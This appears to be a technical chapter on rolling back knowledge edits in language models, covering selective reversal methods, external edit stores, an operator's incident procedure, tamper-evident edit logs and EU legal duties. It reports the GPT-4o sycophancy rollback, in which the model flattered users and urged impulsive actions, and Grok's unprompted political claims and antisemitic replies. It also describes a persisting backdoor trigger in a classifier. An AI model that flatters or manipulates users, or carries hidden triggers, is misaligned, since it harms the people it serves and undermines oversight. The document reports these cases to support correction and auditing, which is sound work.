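Jiang and colleagues tried to remove only selected edits. Their method is for someone who knows which facts to reverse, from a log or a detector, but has neither the original weights nor the saved updates.

It takes the strongest pieces of the matrix and multiplies each number in their columns and rows by a gate, a trainable value between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 removes that number's contribution. Because the original model is not available, the method trains the gates to match the output of a substitute, the edited model with the strongest pieces removed, on the selected facts only. A penalty discourages changes to the model's processing of any word other than the subject of the question. Without this penalty, agreement on the edits that should stay fell from 74% to 23% in one test.

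In the main experiment, the researchers made 100 edits from CounterFact and reversed 50 of them. They compared the gates with two simpler options: dropping the strongest pieces, and editing the 50 facts back with AlphaEdit, using the same substitute as the target. The table gives first-token agreement with the original model for reversed facts and with the edited model for kept facts.

| Method | GPT2-XL with ROME: reversed facts | GPT2-XL with ROME: kept facts | Llama 3 8B with MEMIT: reversed facts | Llama 3 8B with MEMIT: kept facts |
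|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 21% | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Dropping the strongest pieces | 95% | 21% | 61% | 24% |
| Editing back | 85% | 85% | 59% | 77% |
| Gates | 96% | 74% | 59% | 55% |

The first row shows that even with no reversal, about a fifth of the answers to reworded questions began with the original token.

On GPT2-XL, the gates reversed more edits than editing back did but damaged more of the remaining edits. On Llama 3, the two methods reversed the same share, and editing back kept 22 percentage points more of the remaining edits. The gates did better on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, where they kept 77% of the remaining edits with GPT2-XL and ROME, compared with 47% for editing back. The researchers suggest that editing back is harder on ZsRE because the same subjects occur in several edits.

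Reversing edits one at a time did much less damage to the kept edits than reversing them together. On Llama 3 with MEMIT, the average KL divergence on the kept edits fell from 1.63 to 0.26. The reversals themselves were not much more successful. With ROME on GPT2-XL, 95% of the reversed facts matched the original model, about the same as when the researchers reversed 50 together.

The substitute target limits both methods. On Llama 3 it matched the original model on only 61% of the reversed facts, so a method that imitates it is unlikely to do much better. An operator who had written down the old answers could use those as the target instead.

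All these scores are based on the model's outputs, so they may miss information that remains inside it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted a trigger in an image classifier that made it give a chosen wrong answer. Changing the last layer reduced the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but earlier layers still contained the trigger, and it came back after one to ten further training steps. They also prove that no test of outputs alone can show that the old information is gone, because one can always build a model that gives the same outputs but keeps that information in a layer that doesn't affect them. It is not known whether reversed edits in a language model would return as easily, but further training would be a sensible test before relying on a reversal.

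### The Maryland "undo button"

*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much one old copy of a model's weights can help. Its method, developed at the University of Maryland, removes the influence of documents that the model should not have trained on, which is a larger job than undoing one edit. Maryland Today, the university's news service, calls the method a "surgically precise rollback tool" in *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory*.

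Developers routinely save checkpoints, copies of the weights at different stages of training. The method, Model State Arithmetic, takes a checkpoint θ₀ from before the model saw the unwanted documents and trains it on those documents alone, which gives θ₁. The difference between the two is an estimate of what the documents did to the weights. The method then subtracts a multiple of it from the finished model:

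θ_new = θ_final − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Using the checkpoint itself as the model would be simpler, but it would lose everything learned since.

In one test, the researchers trained models on false information about well-known people and things, then tried to restore what the models had known before. An older method, task vectors, does the same subtraction but starts from the finished model instead of an earlier checkpoint. Comparing the two shows what the checkpoint contributes:

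| Model state | Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers | OLMo-2-7B, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the false documents | 64.8% | 49.8% |
| After training on them | 44.3% | 37.6% |
| After subtraction, using an earlier checkpoint | 64.0% | 47.8% |
| After subtraction, using only the finished model | 44.5% | 38.5% |

The subtraction recovered about 96% of the lost accuracy on Llama and 84% on OLMo with the checkpoint, compared with 1% and 7% without it. Rezaei and colleagues think the finished model is a poor starting point because it has already learned from the documents, so training on them again shows little of their original effect.

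The Maryland Today article adds that the method still worked with checkpoints from very early in training. In this test it did, as an OLMo checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion training tokens earlier still brought accuracy back to 45.7%. The oldest checkpoint worked less well when the task was to forget some invented authors and remember others. Accuracy on the authors to be remembered fell to 64%, compared with 82% to 85% with later checkpoints.

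"Surgically precise" is also too strong for that test. Even with the best checkpoint, only 45% of OLMo's answers about the forgotten authors were closest to those of a model that had never read about them. The method is still a clear improvement when someone has the checkpoint and the unwanted documents. For a single factual edit, a saved update would be better because it is the actual change, not an estimate.

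### Moving knowledge out of the weights

Knowledge already in the weights can also be moved to a removable store. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Externalization*, do this for models that handle both images and text. They train the model to forget a concept while training an external memory token to hold it. Attaching the token restores the model's knowledge of the concept. A token can also be edited later, and several can be used at once.

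This method changes where the old answer is stored. An ordinary external edit overrides the old answer, "Lind," but leaves it in the weights. If the fact about Lind were stored in a token instead, removing the token should leave the model with no answer. The method might therefore work for forgetting as well as rollback, but only if training removed the knowledge from the weights, which the model's answers alone can't prove.

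### What separate storage adds to good records

Experiments on weight edits often assume that nobody kept records, while those on external edits usually start with an intact store and base model. None of the studies above stored the same edits in both ways with equally good records of each, so any estimate of how much ease of undoing depends on where edits are stored, rather than on the records kept, is a judgement.

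For the simplest rollbacks, nearly all of the advantage of storing edits outside the weights seems to come from keeping records. A saved copy of the original weights restores the unedited model as exactly as emptying an edit store does. Subtracting the latest saved update restores the previous matrix, apart from rounding. Saved updates also help with attribution, because the operator can multiply each one by a question's vector to see how much it adds to the matrix's output, as with the entries of an additive memory.

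Removing one edit from the middle of a long series is harder when later edits depend on earlier ones, and storing edits separately helps only if it prevents that dependence. SoLA and iReVa prevent it, so the operator can undo an edit by deleting its keys. GRACE does not, so the operator may have to replay the later edits, as with ROME or MEMIT, even though GRACE stores its edits outside the weights.

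Separate storage also protects against poor record-keeping, because the frozen base model automatically serves as a checkpoint. An operator who loses a codebook's log may be unable to remove one edit cleanly, but can still restore the original model by switching off the whole codebook. If the lost records were for weight edits, the operator would have to find another copy of the original model or accept an approximate reversal.

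## Using reversible edits to correct a model in service

Suppose the Okafor appointment falls through on 10 March, the day Lind retires. The next morning, a user complains that the assistant still names Okafor as governor of the central bank. The assistant stores its edits in a GRACE-style codebook, and the operator has to correct the answer without damaging the other edits.

### One incident, from complaint to record

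The operator first tries to reproduce the answer by rerunning the user's whole prompt, including the assistant's instructions, notes and earlier messages, because any of them could contain the name. If the system samples its words at random, the operator should run the prompt about ten times. An answer that appears 30% of the time has a 3% chance of never appearing in ten runs.

Next, the operator checks whether an edit fired. The firing log lists entry 88 as the match. With the codebook switched off, the model answers the same prompt with "Lind", so the edit caused the original answer. If the answer had stayed "Okafor", the operator would have searched the prompt.

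Disabling the entry is better than deleting it at this stage, since the operator may need it as evidence. In an emergency, the safer way to disable entry 88 is to give it a negative radius. It remains the nearest key but can never match, so the base model answers questions about the governor. If GRACE instead skips the entry altogether, those questions go to the next nearest key, whose radius may be wide enough to capture them.

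Either way, the assistant now answers "Lind", but Lind retired yesterday. Reyes made the edit because that answer was about to become wrong, and the rollback restores it. Most edits replace a wrong answer, so the operator should have a replacement ready before disabling an edit. If the edited answer is so harmful that an outdated one is preferable for an hour or two, the operator can disable the edit without waiting for a replacement.

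On 11 March the deputy governor, Brandt, is running the bank until the government names a new governor. The temporary correction should give the answer as "Brandt (acting)" so that GRACE stores it as a separate entry, which can be removed later. If the answer were just "Brandt", GRACE's published rules would merge it with entry 31, which already holds "Brandt" as the answer to the deputy governor question and has a close enough key.

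The operator must also move entry 88 out of the codebook and into the log before adding the replacement. Otherwise the new key would be at distance zero from the disabled one, and GRACE would set the replacement's radius to half that distance, also zero. If nobody can confirm who is in charge, a temporary answer such as "Lind retired on 10 March, and no successor has been announced" is better than any of the three names.

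It is best to make these changes in a copy of the store, run the four groups of test questions on the copy, and then switch live traffic to it. Users then never see "Lind" return while the changes are being made. The operator should also clear any saved answers.

Finally, the operator records who made the decision, the evidence for it, the edit that was wrong, its replacement and a review date. On that date, the software should remind someone to review the edit instead of deleting it, because the assistant would go back to "Lind" if "Brandt (acting)" expired. The firing log shows which questions entry 88 answered between 3 and 11 March, so the company can estimate how many people received the wrong name.

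### How OpenAI and xAI undid changes

Two AI companies have described undoing changes to widely used chatbots. The changes concerned behaviour rather than single facts, and several involved the system prompt, the text a company places before every conversation to tell the model how to act. Staff can change a system prompt without any training because it is outside the weights. Unlike an entry in a fact store, an instruction in the system prompt has no key or radius, so it reaches every conversation, relevant or not.

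OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable.

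The prompt change was quick but only partly corrected the problem. Returning to the earlier model undid the whole update but, like restoring a snapshot, also discarded its good parts, including work on memory and fresher data. OpenAI had no single faulty part to remove. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

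OpenAI's explanation changed within days. Aidan McLaughlin, an employee, first wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and that OpenAI had "found an antidote". OpenAI later listed causes in training and mentioned the system prompt only as a remedy. Outsiders could examine the first explanation only because someone had leaked the prompts. Simon Willison (2025) published the difference between them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The earlier prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Both explanations may be partly right, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates them.

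Testing before the release had not stopped it. Automated test results looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test used to approve releases measured sycophancy. On a smaller scale, an operator testing a replacement edit also risks missing a change that the tests don't measure. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had included too little in its release notes about what had changed.

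xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot on the social network X, had two incidents within two months. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement about the earlier one. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things, including one about why enterprise software is hard to replace. In codebook terms, the edit had an unlimited radius.

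xAI said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees skipping review, and staff a monitoring team around the clock. It didn't name the person or give the wording of the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

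In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI attributed the July incident to an update to code upstream of the chatbot, which added old instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The language model itself had not changed, but Grok went on to praise Hitler and post antisemitic replies. According to the full statement, reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, staff noticed the replies the next morning but did not disable Grok on X until 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

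To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. This is the removal test described earlier, applied to instructions instead of records. The company blamed the instructions not to fear offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human. It deleted the whole set of added instructions, then replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. Replaying real failures is a sensible check, though it can miss related ones that no user had yet provoked.

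The statement gives no figures from the ablations, so nobody outside xAI can tell how much each line contributed. Another change might also explain the behaviour. PolitiFact points out that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI's statement does not mention this. To identify the cause convincingly, xAI would have had to test Grok with each set of instructions removed separately and with both removed, because either set alone might have caused the behaviour.

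On 12 July Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's political leanings through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post. His explanation is a single remark, not an experiment, but it is plausible because a tendency learned from a large amount of text will show up in many more situations than a few instructions can anticipate.

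In these cases, noticing and diagnosing the problem took much of the time. OpenAI watched its update for two days before acting, and more than three hours passed between xAI's first observations and the shutdown. Storing edits outside the weights makes repairs faster, but someone still has to notice the fault and find its cause.

### When to keep a correction outside the weights

External edits suit urgent corrections because an edit with GRACE takes a fraction of a second and the operator can withdraw it just as quickly. They also suit disputed corrections. If a retired official complains that the assistant has wrongly accused them of fraud, the operator can block the claim the same day, investigate, and then either remove the block or make it permanent. Changing the weights before anyone knows who is right would be premature. External edits are useful for temporary corrections too, such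 as "Brandt (acting)", which someone will have to withdraw within weeks.

A codebook is poorly suited to a correction with many consequences. If a country adopts a new currency, for example, prices, wages, exchange rates, tax thresholds and the wording of contracts all change. The codebook would need separate entries for thousands of questions, many of which depend on one another. Editing a single fact in the weights would not solve this either. The model needs further training on new text, or a retrieval store of up-to-date documents, from which it can at least work out some of the consequences.

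External edits also fail when a company releases its model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the unedited model, and even if the company supplies the edit store too, they don't have to use it. The company has to put the correction in the weights of the next version, and copies of the old version will remain in use.

If only a few people are allowed to inspect the store, easy reversal can also help someone hide a change. An employee could add an entry a week before an election, remove it the day after, and leave the store exactly as it was. If a company can't let a second team or an outside auditor read the store, it is probably safer to put corrections through the normal release process for new models, where more people are likely to see them.

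Often the best choice is to use both. The external edit corrects the model until the next version is ready. The operator then switches off the entry, asks the test questions again, and can remove the entry if the new base model answers correctly without it. If operators don't remove old entries, they accumulate, and one may eventually override a newer and better answer in the weights.

### Keeping the log complete and unaltered

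One objection to this procedure is that it depends on a log that people can forget to fill in or can change afterwards, and Grok's history supports that objection. xAI began publishing its prompts after the May incident, so the public should have been able to find the instructions behind the July one. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reported that the line about not being afraid to offend people was missing from the published history, which xAI was updating by hand.

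Alteration is the easier problem to solve. The software can attach to each record a short code that depends on the record and on the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

H is the same kind of one-way function used earlier for encryption keys. If someone changes the author's name in record 412, h₄₁₂ changes, and so does every later code. A person who controls the log could recalculate all of these codes, so the company should regularly give the latest one to someone outside that person's reach, such as an auditor. If there is a dispute, the auditor can then ask for the records, recompute the chain and compare the result with the code they were given.

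A chain like this can't reveal a change that nobody recorded. To prevent such changes, the company can require every edit to be logged before it takes effect. When the service loads a store, it computes a code from the whole store and refuses to run unless the newest log record contains the same code. An employee who adds an entry without logging it then gets an error. Willison similarly recommended that xAI have its published prompts update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

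In the July case, according to xAI, other software had appended the old instructions, so a check on the main prompt file might have found nothing wrong. The service should therefore compute the code from all the instructions that reach the model, just before the user's words are added. Someone who can replace the service's software could still get around this. The company can make that harder by giving control of the software and the log to different people, but those people could still collude.

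### What European law requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers information about identifiable people, including the name of a central bank governor in an edit and the name of the employee who entered the edit. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected "without undue delay". Article 17 lets them have data erased on certain grounds, for example when an organisation no longer needs it or processed it unlawfully. Article 18 lets them restrict its use while the organisation checks a disputed claim. Article 19 requires the organisation to report these changes to everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

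These rules make it riskier to roll back an edit without a replacement. If the edit corrected a false accusation against the retired official and the company disabled it because it misfired on someone else's question, the assistant would repeat the accusation. The company would have undone a correction that the law may require.

The Commission has proposed reforms to the GDPR. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that in June 2026 they were still before the Council, which represents the member states, and that the Council's latest compromise text had deleted three of the four main changes.

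It is less clear whether an external edit satisfies an erasure request, because the old information stays in the weights. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, the French data protection authority, CNIL, accepts that requests about a trained model raise special difficulties, and that an organisation may take disproportionate cost and complexity into account. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, the usual remedy is retraining, which an organisation can do periodically to handle many requests at once. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL expects robust output filters or other measures. It prefers general rules against producing personal data to blacklists of names. An edit store with one entry for each person who requested erasure would be such a blacklist, and would itself be sensitive.

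The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An assistant that answers general questions would usually fall outside it. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 20*, also published by the Commission, requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. If the system poses a risk, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. According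 to aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, organisations that use a high-risk system must suspend use if they believe it poses a risk, and keep the logs they control for six months.

None of these high-risk duties applied in late 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to National Law Review (2026), the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems already on the market by the new dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

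One duty to correct did begin on 2 December 2026. The same law bans supplying AI systems without adequate safeguards if they foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Its introduction says providers should also take reasonable corrective measures when users get around the safeguards. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, including whether it is open-source. The suggested safeguards include prompt guardrails and output filters, which operate outside the weights and so protect only people who use the system through a service that runs them.

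An edit log helps with most of these duties but does not fulfil any of them alone:

| Duty | What the log contributes | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct personal data (GDPR, Article 16) | The correction and its date | Tests showing that it works for other wordings |
| Erase personal data (Article 17) | A list of entries and sources to delete | Removal from summaries, backups and the log itself |
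| Restrict disputed data (Article 18) | The reason and the dates of the restriction | A block on other records that make the same claim |
| Inform recipients (Article 19) | The dates when the edit was active | A record of who received the data |
| Record events (AI Act, Article 12) | A history of changes to the store | A firing log of what the system did in use |
| Investigate and correct faults (AI Act, Article 20) | The likely cause and the previous state | The repair itself, and notices to customers and authorities |

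Keeping the log conflicts with erasure when a record contains text that someone has asked the company to erase. The AI Act does not give the company a general right to keep that text, because its six-month rule applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The *General Data Protection Regulation* allows an organisation to keep data for a legal obligation or legal claims, but only as far as necessary. The company therefore has to justify each field separately. It may well need to prove that it disabled edit E-0412 on 11 March, but it is much harder to argue that it needs Okafor's name to do so.

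Erasing the name would normally break the chain of codes that protects the log. One way around this is to keep the text in a separate file and put only a code for it in the chained record:

c = H(r, text)

Here r is a long random number stored beside the text. Without r, anyone could work out the name by applying H to likely names until one matched the code. To erase the name, the operator destroys both the text and r, including any backup copies. The chain still passes the auditor's check, and the record still shows that someone made an edit and when someone else disabled it. Nobody can then restore the edit from the log, so the operator should first be sure that the replacement works.
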